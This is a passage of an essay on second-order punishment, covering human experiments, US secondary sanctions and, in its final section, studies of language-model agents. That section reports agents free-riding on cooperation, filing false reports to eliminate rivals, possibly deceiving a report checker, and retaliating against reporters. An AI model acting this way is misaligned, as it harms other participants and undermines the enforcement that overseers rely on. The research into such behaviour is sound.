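In all these games, the people who could punish had also suffered from the defection. People may judge a bystander differently. Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *When do we punish people who don't?*, used games with real money and stories about everyday situations, such as a boss who does nothing about employees who misbehave. The person who failed to punish was sometimes the victim of the offence and sometimes an observer. Participants consistently punished observers who did nothing, but they punished victims who did nothing less, and sometimes not at all.

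Kiyonari and Barclay found no punishment of non-punishers, possibly in part because people think victims have a right to forgive. A group member who does not punish a defector in a public goods game has also lost money to that defector, and so resembles a victim. The experiments did not test this explanation.

Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, studied groups of third parties who could punish one another. The 516 participants were students in Newcastle, United Kingdom, and Sonipat, India. Two players started with 40 points each, and each decided whether to send 16 points to the other, which the experimenters tripled. One or three third parties, with 60 points each, then decided how much to punish each player in every possible case. A third party could spend 1 point to take 3 away from a player. In one version with three third parties, they could then punish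 one another at the same rate.

In both the United Kingdom and India, third parties most heavily punished people who had exploited a cooperator, and they punished fellow third parties who had not punished a defector. In the United Kingdom, they also strongly punished third parties who had fined a cooperator. In India, failing to punish a defector was the only third-party choice that drew notable punishment.

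The British results show how such second-order punishment can support a norm. A player who keeps the 16 points while the other player sends theirs gets 88 points instead of 72. Third parties must spend a little over 5 points between them to cancel this gain. Each British third party punished less when there were two others, as expected from second-order free-riding, although the three together still punished more than one alone. When they could also punish one another, they punished defectors enough to make cooperating with a cooperator more profitable than defecting. In India, the option to punish other third parties did not make cooperation the more profitable choice.

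Yet the players did not cooperate more. In the United Kingdom, 67% cooperated when there was one third party, 81% when there were three, and 63% when the three could punish one another. None of these differences was significant. The game was played only once, so players had no chance to learn that defecting was no longer profitable.

The setting also made second-order punishment unusually easy. Third parties made these decisions for 30 possible situations, only one or two of which affected anyone's earnings. Nobody could retaliate, because the game ended after these decisions. The third parties' only role in the game was to decide whether to punish, which may have made punishing seem like a duty.

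Kamei and colleagues attribute the results to a wish to do what others do, and cite earlier experiments in which people punished more if they expected others to. Those experiments come closer to the evidence needed to support Henrich and Boyd's theory of conformity, though people who punish may simply assume that others are like them. Third parties may instead have disliked seeing someone keep more money by not punishing. That might explain the Indian results, but it does not easily explain why British third parties also punished those who had spent money fining cooperators.

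### Outside the laboratory

People approve of other sanctions besides fines. Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people how appropriate it was to respond to various violations with gossip, ostracism or confrontation. Everywhere, the less appropriate people found the behaviour, the more appropriate they found these responses. Countries less accepting of ostracism and physical confrontation were more accepting of gossip. Gossip takes little effort, and because it is hard to trace, people who gossip about an offender have less reason to fear revenge. But approving of a response is much weaker than punishing people who fail to make it.

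In *Reciprocity: Weak or strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that experiments show people are willing to punish at their own expense, but not that such punishment sustains cooperation in real societies. Anthropologists' accounts of small societies contain few cases of individuals who punish a free rider alone and at great personal loss. People there more often use sanctions that demand little of the punisher, such as ridicule, or punish together so that nobody takes a large risk. Kamei and Putterman cite field experiments among strangers in cities that support part of this argument, because fear of retaliation deterred people from confronting those who broke a norm.

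*Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) provides an important case on the other side. The Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa, raid neighbouring peoples for cattle without a central authority to command them. Mathew and Boyd collected information on 88 raids, which often involved several hundred warriors. Most of the warriors were neither relatives nor close acquaintances, and they risked death. Some deserted or held back from the fighting, and their communities punished them with beatings and fines.

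The Turkana have no police but punish severely, so punishment is not confined to laboratories or modern states. However, they decide on these penalties and carry them out as a community, as Guala would expect. The case resembles the model of coordinated punishment by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles more than a public goods game in which each player decides alone. It is evidence against the view that punishment is unimportant in small societies, but weaker evidence that individuals there regularly make large personal sacrifices to punish others.

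### Do the two kinds of anger go together?

Axelrod assumed that a person who punishes most defections will also punish most failures to punish. Most of these experiments compare averages, so they cannot show whether the same individuals do both. But if the assumption held generally, groups that readily punish defectors would also punish non-punishers, and often they don't. Kiyonari and Barclay found no punishment of non-punishers, Kamei and Putterman found little, and students in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment punished non-punishers less than punishers. The results fit the assumption better when the non-punisher is a bystander, as in the experiments by Martin and colleagues and by Kamei and colleagues.

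The norm in Axelrod's game collapsed when Galan and Izquierdo made the fines for not punishing much milder. The experiments suggest that they were right to doubt the original fines, at least among people who share a common project. Axelrod's fines may be more realistic for people who are expected to enforce a rule, such as managers or referees.

The metanorms game also leaves out anger at one's own punisher, the kind of anger that appeared most reliably when experimenters allowed it. Suppose that a defector in Axelrod's game always retaliated by fining the punisher 9. Punishing a defection would then lower the punisher's payoff by 11 instead of 2, and it would be the better choice only when *S* × *V* exceeded 11/162, or about 0.068, more than five times the original threshold. In a fully vengeful group, players defect only when *S* is below about 0.02, so anyone who saw a defection would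 do better not to punish it.

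## Secondary sanctions: states that punish non-participants

In the experiments, people often left non-punishers alone, but governments have been readier to penalise them, at least when they are foreign companies. If a government bans its own companies from trading with a country, companies elsewhere can take over the business and the target loses little. To prevent this, the government can also impose secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign parties for dealing with the target.

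### The choice for a bank or a company

The United States can put pressure on a foreign bank that handles payments for a Russian arms maker, even though the bank is not a party to the war in Ukraine and its own country's law may allow the payments. The bank probably needs correspondent accounts, which are accounts at American banks through which foreign banks send and receive dollars. If the United States threatens to close them, the bank has to choose between its Russian customers and access to dollars. A manufacturer may face a similar choice between one customer and American parts, licences or buyers.

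Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns $20 million a year from Russian customers and $300 million from business that requires dollars. If *q* is the chance that the United States cuts it off, dropping the Russians is the better choice when

*q* × 300 > 20

which is true when *q* is above about 7%. A small bank that earned the same $20 million from Russians but only $10 million from dollar business would keep the Russians even if it were certain to be cut off. Secondary sanctions therefore tend to push the trade towards firms with little to lose.

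The table maps four cases onto the model. In each, the United States is the punisher.

| Case | Violator | Non-participant | What it gives up by joining in | Second-order penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipeline, 1982 | Soviet Union | European equipment makers | Pipeline contracts | Loss of American goods and technology |
| Iran, 2018 | Iran | European companies | Iranian trade and investments | Loss of American business and finance |
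| War industry, 2023 | Russia | Foreign banks | Russian customers | Loss of dollar accounts |
| Oil, 2025 | Russia | India | Discounted oil | Extra 25% duty on its exports |

A state that imposes secondary sanctions also loses something, such as cheap imports, export sales or the goodwill of allies. Many of the firms it targets, and their governments, never agreed that the trade should stop, so they are not true second-order free riders.

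### The Soviet gas pipeline

Axelrod's example of a metanorm between states was the American attempt in 1982 to punish foreign firms for supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to it. The ban kept General Electric from exporting rotors for compressors that West European companies were to supply (Congressional Research Service, 1982). France and West Germany reaffirmed that they would keep supplying equipment. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences.

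The British and French governments responded by ordering companies to carry out their contracts, so a company had to break either its own country's law or the American one. Several European firms defied the ban, Robert MacNeil reported in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote*. The House of Representatives prepared to vote on overturning it. In September, pipeline equipment from a British firm, John Brown Engineering, was being loaded onto a Soviet freighter in Scotland. American officials planned only limited sanctions against the firm while denying that they were backing down, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

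By 9 November, American orders had denied export privileges to firms in four European countries, and Reagan's advisers were discussing how to end the dispute, according to minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Four days later, Reagan acknowledged in an address (Reagan Library, 1982) that the allies had not agreed with the extended embargo. He cancelled both the December and the June measures because of an "expectation of firm allied commitments" in four areas of economic policy towards the Soviet bloc, according to a directive also at the Reagan Library. Hansard's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* records that Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher welcomed the decision in Parliament because it freed John Brown from heavy penalties for trying to fulfil existing contracts.

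Riddle, an online journal about Russia, describes the outcome as a way for Reagan to save face. The evidence favours this view over the possible defence that the penalties pushed the allies into a common policy. Reagan gave up the penalties in return for commitments he expected but did not yet have, and France denied being a party to the agreement. The Soviet Union began delivering gas through the pipeline in 1984.

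Riddle attributes the failure to the United States' unwillingness to bear the costs of its own policy. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union to keep a promise to American farmers, so the allies thought it hypocritical of him to demand that they give up their trade.

The policy had a serious purpose. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, warned in *Is the Soviet Gas Pipeline a Steel Noose?* that the line would supply five NATO members and expose them to energy blackmail. Russia's gas cuts to Europe in 2022 make that fear look reasonable, but they do not show that penalising John Brown could have prevented Europe's dependence on Russian gas.

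### Iran and the EU blocking statute

In 2018 the United States left an international agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and threatened to sanction foreign companies that kept trading with Iran. The European Union considered Iran to be keeping the agreement, and extended its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, to cover the renewed American sanctions. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the sanctions it lists and lets them sue to recover losses those sanctions cause.

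A company that left Iran could therefore face a European penalty for joining in the American punishment. But the American threat was much larger. Total, a French oil company with a stake in an Iranian gas field, said in 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project, and it left Iran. The EU's imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019.

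The statute is also hard to enforce, because a company can leave a market for many reasons. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Iran's Bank Melli and a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. It held that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but may have to prove that it was not obeying American sanctions if the evidence suggests that it was.

Countries with less to lose kept buying from Iran. The BBC, as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *As Iran Drags Feet on Nuke Talks, Trump Signs Order Threatening Tariffs* (2026), reported that more than 100 countries still traded with Iran and that China had bought over $14 billion of Iranian products in the year to October 2025.

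The conflict between European and American law narrowed in September 2025, when United Nations sanctions on Iran returned and the EU reinstated its own, including a ban on Iranian oil. President Donald Trump broadened the American threat on 6 February 2026 by signing *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Iran* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that allowed tariffs on any country buying from Iran. *Trump Sets Process for Iran Tariffs But Does Not Apply Them* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that he imposed none at the time. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind such tariffs did not authorise them, and Trump ended them in *Ending certain tariff actions* (White House).

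### Banks that serve Russia's war industry

In December 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that exposed foreign banks to sanctions if they handled significant transactions for Russia's war industry. The Treasury could freeze such a bank's American assets or restrict its correspondent accounts. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the war industry to include large Russian banks such as Sberbank.

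Chinese banks reacted before the Treasury had made much use of the power, delaying or refusing payments from Russia. According to Chinese customs data, exports to Russia were about 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, and about 14% lower in April. But for the whole of 2024 they were about 4% higher than in 2023, so much of the trade either continued or moved to other routes. These totals include cars and clothing as well as machine tools, so they are a better measure of the banks' caution than of supplies to Russia's weapons factories.

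In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping a Russian state bank evade sanctions. Banks still risk such penalties. When Trump waived a newer set of sanctions in October 2026, he left the measures under earlier executive orders on Russia in place, according to IANS's *Trump waives Russia oil tariffs under Graham Act, bringing relief to India* (2026).

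### India and Russian oil

In August 2025 Trump put an extra 25% duty on Indian goods because India was importing Russian oil. Exporters of clothing and jewellery lost American sales, while the refiners buying the oil kept their discount. The duty could therefore change the refiners' behaviour only through the Indian government.

India was still importing about 1.8 million barrels of Russian crude a day in November 2025. Imports fell to about 1.2 million in December, after the United States had sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers. Refiners that dealt with those companies risked penalties themselves, and that risk probably influenced them more than the tariff did.

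Trump removed the duty from 7 February 2026. In his order, *Modifying Duties To Address Threats to the United States* (Federal Register, 2026), he cited India's commitment to stop importing Russian oil directly or indirectly, and told officials to watch for new imports and recommend whether to restore the duty. But the removal was part of a trade deal (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Removes India's 25% Russia-Related Tariff After Deal*, 2026), so it was not simply a reward for buying less oil.

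India kept buying Russian oil. When war with Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, India and China bought record amounts from Russia. Outlook India's *Iran War Oil Crisis Explained* (2026) lists an American sanctions waiver among the causes. India defended its purchases as essential to its energy security, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump, PM Modi Will Resolve '100% Tariff' Issue Over Russian Oil Purchases* (2026).

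Congress then passed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which Trump signed on 18 September 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026), the president had to impose duties of up to 100% within 30 days on goods from two groups of countries. The first was the five largest importers of Russian oil or gas, if they knowingly made new purchases after the deadline. The second was the five countries that did most to help Russia evade oil sanctions, and the conduct of private firms was enough to put a country in this group. The Act also extended the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996.

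Limiting the penalty to five importers makes enforcement easier, because the United States does not have to confront every buyer at once. It also weakens the incentive to buy less. The US Trade Representative must identify the five largest importers again every 180 days, and there will always be a top five, even if every country halves its purchases. The sixth-largest importer can continue without a penalty. The Trade Representative can lower the duty for a country that takes "significant steps" to reduce its purchases, but the Act does not define that phrase.

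On 16 October, two days before the deadline, Trump imposed and waived the duties in a single order. IANS reported that the waiver has no end date. The table shows India's imports of Russian crude, measured by the shipping data firm Kpler and reported in IANS's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Million barrels a day | Stage of the Graham Act |
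|---|---|---|
| July | 2.8 | Before the Senate vote |
| September | 1.87 | Trump signs it |
| October | 2.05 | Trump waives the duties |
| November | 1.65 | Waiver in force |

Imports fell by a third between July and September, which looks like a response to the bill. Refiners began reducing their exposure while the bill was still before Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Deferred 100% US tariffs offer only temporary relief to India* (2026). Price alone would not have led them to replace cheap Russian crude with more expensive oil, which they also did, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian refiners de-risked in advance, Trump's Russia sanctions waiver a ‘temporary’ relief* (2026).

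The fall in November is harder to interpret because refiners had commercial reasons to buy less, regardless of any tariff. Oil takes weeks to arrive, so refiners ordered some of it before they knew about the waiver. But Kpler attributes the fall to better supplies from the Middle East, smaller Russian discounts and high freight rates. Kommersant's *Индия сократит импорт российской нефти до минимума с февраля* (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reported that sellers of Russian oil were not cutting prices as quickly as their Gulf competitors.

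India imported about 27% less Russian crude per day in October than in July, by Kpler's count, even though the value of its Russian fossil fuel purchases reached a record €6.4 billion that month, according to Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air data reported in The Hitavada's *India’s Russian oil imports touch record EURO 6.4 bn in October* (2026). The most likely explanation is that each barrel cost more.

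### What a single enforcer can and cannot do

Axelrod's metanorm depends on many players being willing to punish, but the United States can close a bank's dollar accounts without anyone's help. As long as it considers enforcement worthwhile, nobody has to punish it for failing to punish, so the regress ends there.

The disadvantage is that enforcement stops when that one government no longer wants to bear the burden. In August 2026, Trump's officials called the tariff powers "crucial" to ending the war in Ukraine in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). By October, Trump was trying to lower energy prices with Russian supplies, according to CBS News' *Trump waives tariffs on largest buyers of Russian oil* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘India diversified imports, but hard to pivot in one day’* (2026) reported Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument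 that countries such as India had already diversified voluntarily and could not change suppliers in a day.

Congress had tried to add another level of enforcement by requiring the president to impose the duties, but the Act lets him waive them after certifying that a waiver is in the national interest and sending Congress a report. Raufoglu reports in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect* that a Republican and a Democrat had asked Trump to keep any waiver narrow and temporary, and that members of both parties criticised the one he issued.

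The Act's sponsors are concerned with the largest buyers because those buyers finance the war. Senator Blumenthal's office's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026) describes the aim as depriving Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, of that revenue. The best argument for secondary sanctions in general is that, when some countries stop buying a product, the seller can offer it to others at a discount, so countries that enforce the norm make the product cheaper for those that do not. A credible threat can prevent this even if it is rarely carried out, and the reaction of Chinese banks in early 2024 shows that it can work quickly.

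Critics reply that such power is easy to misuse. The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 11, but Representatives Gregory Meeks and Don Beyer objected to the breadth of the powers it gave the president, according to Grosswald's *Senate Passes the Graham Sanctions Act 86 to 11* (2026). A dominant enforcer can also threaten secondary sanctions for a purpose that few others share, much as Boyd and Richerson's punishers could enforce "anything else". In 2018 the threat worked on European companies even though their governments wanted them to stay in Iran.

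### When the enforcer looks like the offender

Players in the metanorms game all agree on what counts as a defection, but states often disagree. The EU saw the American sanctions of 2018 as the violation, so it used its blocking statute to punish companies for helping to enforce them. Each side penalised conduct that the other required, as happened in the group of 21 when its members disagreed about whether Ben had fined Anna.

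Selective enforcement strengthens the objection. In October 2026 the EU was the third-largest buyer of Russian fossil fuels, at €2.2 billion, according to The Hitavada. Yet the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the EU counts as a "country" under the Graham Act. The Act also exempts countries that buy less than 15% of Russia's gas exports and are taking significant steps to reduce their purchases. There may be good reasons for this exemption, but an Indian refiner could fairly ask why it covers gas and not oil.

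The EU supports some penalties on outsiders. Its November 2026 sanctions on Russia included foreign firms that it accused of defying its restrictions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets Russian banks, energy firms, offshore traders in new sanctions* (2026). Its position on such penalties seems to depend partly on whether it accepts the norm behind them.

### Trading beyond the enforcer's reach

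Each use of the threat gives foreign firms a reason to rely less on the dollar. If the bank in the earlier example cut its dollar earnings from $300 million to $100 million, it would drop its Russian customers only if the chance of being cut off exceeded 20%, instead of 7%, so the next threat would have to be three times as credible to have the same effect.

Building an alternative is difficult, though. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to let businesses trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. INSTEX could not protect firms that also wanted to sell in the United States, because the US government could penalise them for trading with Iran in any currency.

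Russia and China have gone further. China has run its own system for cross-border payments in yuan since 2015, and Russian officials say that roubles and yuan now settle more than 90% of trade between the two countries. This protects small banks that specialise in Russian business better than it protects China's largest banks, which still need dollars for customers elsewhere.

Tariffs can apply whatever currency a country trades in. Even if India paid for all its Russian oil in rupees, its exporters would still lose sales under a 100% American tariff. To escape that threat, India would have to find other buyers for its goods.

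## What language-model agents do when they can punish or report

A language-model agent is a program that acts on the output of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Experimenters describe a situation to the model in words, carry out the action it chooses and describe the result. Since 2024 they have had such agents play many of the games in the earlier sections. Most of these experiments were not designed to detect second-order free-riding. Whether they could have revealed it anyway depends on what an agent would have saved by not punishing or reporting.

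### A choice between two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people. Seven agents, all using the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided among that group's members. Members of the group with sanctions then had 20 more tokens. An agent could use each of these to add 1 token to another member's total or remove 3, and it kept any it did not use.

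The table counts an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
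| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all contributed less than the other four models. Agents whose cooperation declined were more likely to justify their choices by citing the gains from free-riding. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each. All of these models date from before March 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the ranking is a poor guide to current agents.

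Every model used more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. The GPT-4o agents had no free riders to punish, so their rare use of punishment is not evidence of second-order free-riding. Average payoffs give a rough estimate of how much agents spent on punishing, because each token spent this way destroys 4 (1 from the punisher and 3 from the target), while a reward only moves a token between agents. The shortfall in payoffs implies that the average GPT-4o agent spent almost nothing on punishing and the average Llama agent spent about one token a round, even though nobody in the Llama groups contributed as little as 5.

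Most o1-mini agents stayed out of the group with sanctions. Staying out is not second-order free-riding either, because an agent outside the group gets nothing from the fund that the group's enforcement protects.

Agents also avoided peer punishment when they wrote the rules themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs, across three environments, in which agents discussed what rules to adopt. They proposed many penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to impose. No run produced a rule requiring an agent to give up some of its own payoff to punish another. Agents avoid the second-order free-rider problem if an overseer enforces the rules for free, but these agents did not have to say who would fund the overseer.

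Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set out to test whether agents would free-ride on one another's sanctions. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, each told to care only about its own total payoff, traded three goods for 200 rounds while Ng and Shen gradually added up to 16 disruptive agents. In one of eight versions, agents could pay to sanction a cheat. The most successful version instead used mediation, in which a neutral program carried out trades for agents that delegated to it. Delegating protects an agent's own trade, so the agent has a selfish reason to take part that a punisher usually lacks.

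### Metanorms and a shared lake

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) tested Axelrod's metanorms with language-model agents. As in Axelrod's game, successful strategies gained a larger share of the next generation. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that the agents could evolve to punish those who failed to punish cheating. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues thought the other agents had come to see such punishment as disrupting order.

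In Axelrod's program, agents can punish only defectors and those who let defectors off. A language model told to be vengeful has to decide who deserves punishment, and where cheating is normal, it may choose the person who objects. The result fits Boyd and Richerson's conclusion that punishment can stabilise whatever behaviour is common. Ten runs cannot show whether the metanorm would have lasted in the other cases, since Axelrod's own version looked stable until researchers ran it for far longer.

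Anagnou and Salge also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 agents decided over 12 rounds how much to give one another. The higher-scoring half survived each game, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. When the researchers added costly punishment, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than without it. Agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they lost resources.

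In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had ten agents fish from a shared lake for up to 50 rounds. Each agent decided how hard to fish and whether to punish someone, saw how much the others had earned, and then proposed and voted on a policy for the community. The researchers did not tell the agents how their actions determined their payoffs.

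Survival times differed widely among the seven models. When fish stocks recovered quickly, DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit, while groups using GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds. Groups with neither the vote nor information about others' success survived for an average of 16 rounds, compared with 21 overall. A shared policy could be enough by itself to prolong survival, as groups that started with selfish instructions and had only the vote lasted 38 rounds on average.

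The experiment is a weak test of second-order free-riding. Gupta and colleagues list the cost of punishing as 0 and the loss to the target as 10, so with those settings an agent saved nothing by leaving punishment to others. They tested what happened without punishment only in a simulation of simpler agents with fixed rules, where cooperation collapsed faster after punishment ended.

### Comparing agents with people

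*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared agents with students in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who had taken part in the experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. The agents played ten rounds in groups of four. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another agent. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

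| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

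The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every size. Teo also found no sign of retaliation, as agents that lost tokens to punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next.

The prompts may explain both results. The punishment-stage prompts that Teo prints list only the current round's contributions, so an agent knew of no earlier punishment to avenge. The contribution-stage prompts do not mention that punishment may follow, so an agent could at most have noticed that it had earned less than expected. Teo adds that the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment, and that which agents were targeted changed with the wording. The experiment therefore shows little about how agents respond to a threat they know about. It is also a poor test of second-order free-riding, because so much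 of the punishment went to high contributors that an agent often helped its group by not punishing.

Agents may also need less enforcement, because their contributions seldom decline over time as people's do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that contributions fell in only one of the 11 models with complete results. Contributions ended higher than they started in seven models and at the same level in three.

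### False reports against rivals

An agent that reports a violation leaves the penalty to someone else. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies reporting in three competitive environments of 15 rounds each.

| Environment | Agents | How an agent earns its reward | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | 16, 32 or 64 | Votes from 64 simulated users for its posts | Meta's advertising policies |
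| Chatbot services | 16, 32 or 64 | Beating a rival's answer in a vote by five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies |
| Fishing | 4 to 20 | Its catch from a shared lake | A United Nations code of conduct |

All the agents in the main experiments used a Qwen3 model, and half of them were non-compliant. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt made agents non-compliant by training them on bad advice and insecure code, which is unrelated to the three environments but tends to make a model misbehave more generally. The compliant agents in those runs received similar training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the researchers told the non-compliant agents to win at all costs, and sometimes also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system. A separate model judged which agents had broken the rules. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge for 81–89% of agents.

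Under the first version of the rules, any report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing from then on. In the marketing and chatbot environments, non-compliant agents with the special training filed many false reports, though nobody had trained them to do so. Some of them, but no compliant agents, wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors. Compliant agents were removed almost as fast as these non-compliant agents.

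In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives, because a marketer gains from the removal of any rival, while a fisher gains most from the removal of someone who is emptying the lake. This suggests that the agents used reports strategically. Agents that the researchers had simply told to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

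These experiments test whether agents abuse enforcement more than whether they refuse to enforce. At first, agents lost nothing by reporting a competitor, and they benefited if it was removed. They therefore had little reason to leave the reporting to others, but they could also gain by reporting the innocent, as punishers can when they benefit from a reputation for punishing.

### Making false reports less useful

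Ye and Steinhardt first added a small language model to check each report, so that only agents it judged guilty were at risk of removal. But an agent could keep filing false reports until one succeeded. They then tried a harsher rule, called Backfire, which removed any agent whose report the checker rejected, even if the report was an honest mistake.

A better approach was to keep a reliability score for each agent. If the checker has confirmed *v* of its reports and rejected *f*, the score is

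(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent therefore starts with a score of two thirds. When agents report someone, the program adds up their scores and checks the accused only if the total reaches two thirds. A single report from a new agent is enough, but reports from agents with poor records count for less.

An agent can exploit this score by mixing true reports with false ones. To prevent that, Ye and Steinhardt made each false report count for more than the one before:

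(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *k* sets how much more a false report counts than a true one. The table shows the scores of an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports, with *k* set to 3.

| Reports checked | Simple score | Score with escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 4 true, 4 false | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

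After ten reports of each kind, it would take two more reports from such agents to trigger a check under the simple score, and ten more with escalating penalties.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better. The first three columns of numbers are for non-compliant agents with the special training, and the last column is each rule's worst score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of non-compliant agent.

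| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Simple score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Ye and Steinhardt's best rule removed half the share of compliant agents that the original rule did, for the same share of violators removed. Backfire did very well when agents were told to abuse the system, because they lied often and it removed them for lying. But when agents in the marketing environment were told only to win, Backfire removed about twice the share of compliant agents that escalating penalties did, for a similar share of violators.

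The repair could bring back the second-order free-rider problem, because once a mistaken report lowers an agent's score or leads to its removal, saying nothing is safer than reporting. Ye and Steinhardt leave for future work the question of how to encourage more reports. They also acknowledge that a clever agent might learn to deceive the checker.

Removal is also a severe penalty. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that sanctions among agents need institutions that make them proportional and reversible. Escalating penalties make the punishment of false reporters more proportional, but an agent removed because the checker wrongly found it guilty still cannot return.

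### When reporting brings revenge or achieves nothing

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents could steal, assault one another, set fires and report crimes. All the agents used xAI's Grok model because Grok agents had been the most violent in the earlier simulation that the town was based on.

Better evidence made reports more effective. When victims could report from anywhere, a signed record of every action confirmed 92% of reports, while witnesses confirmed 42%. Agents committed fewer crimes with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In the same study, half of the sanctioned agents' next crimes came within an hour of game time after a sanction. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this result mostly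 reflects that agent's behaviour.

Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them. This differs from Teo's result and suggests that agents may retaliate when they know whom to blame. Reporting is then risky, as confronting a strikebreaker is, and an agent could avoid the risk by leaving the reporting to others.

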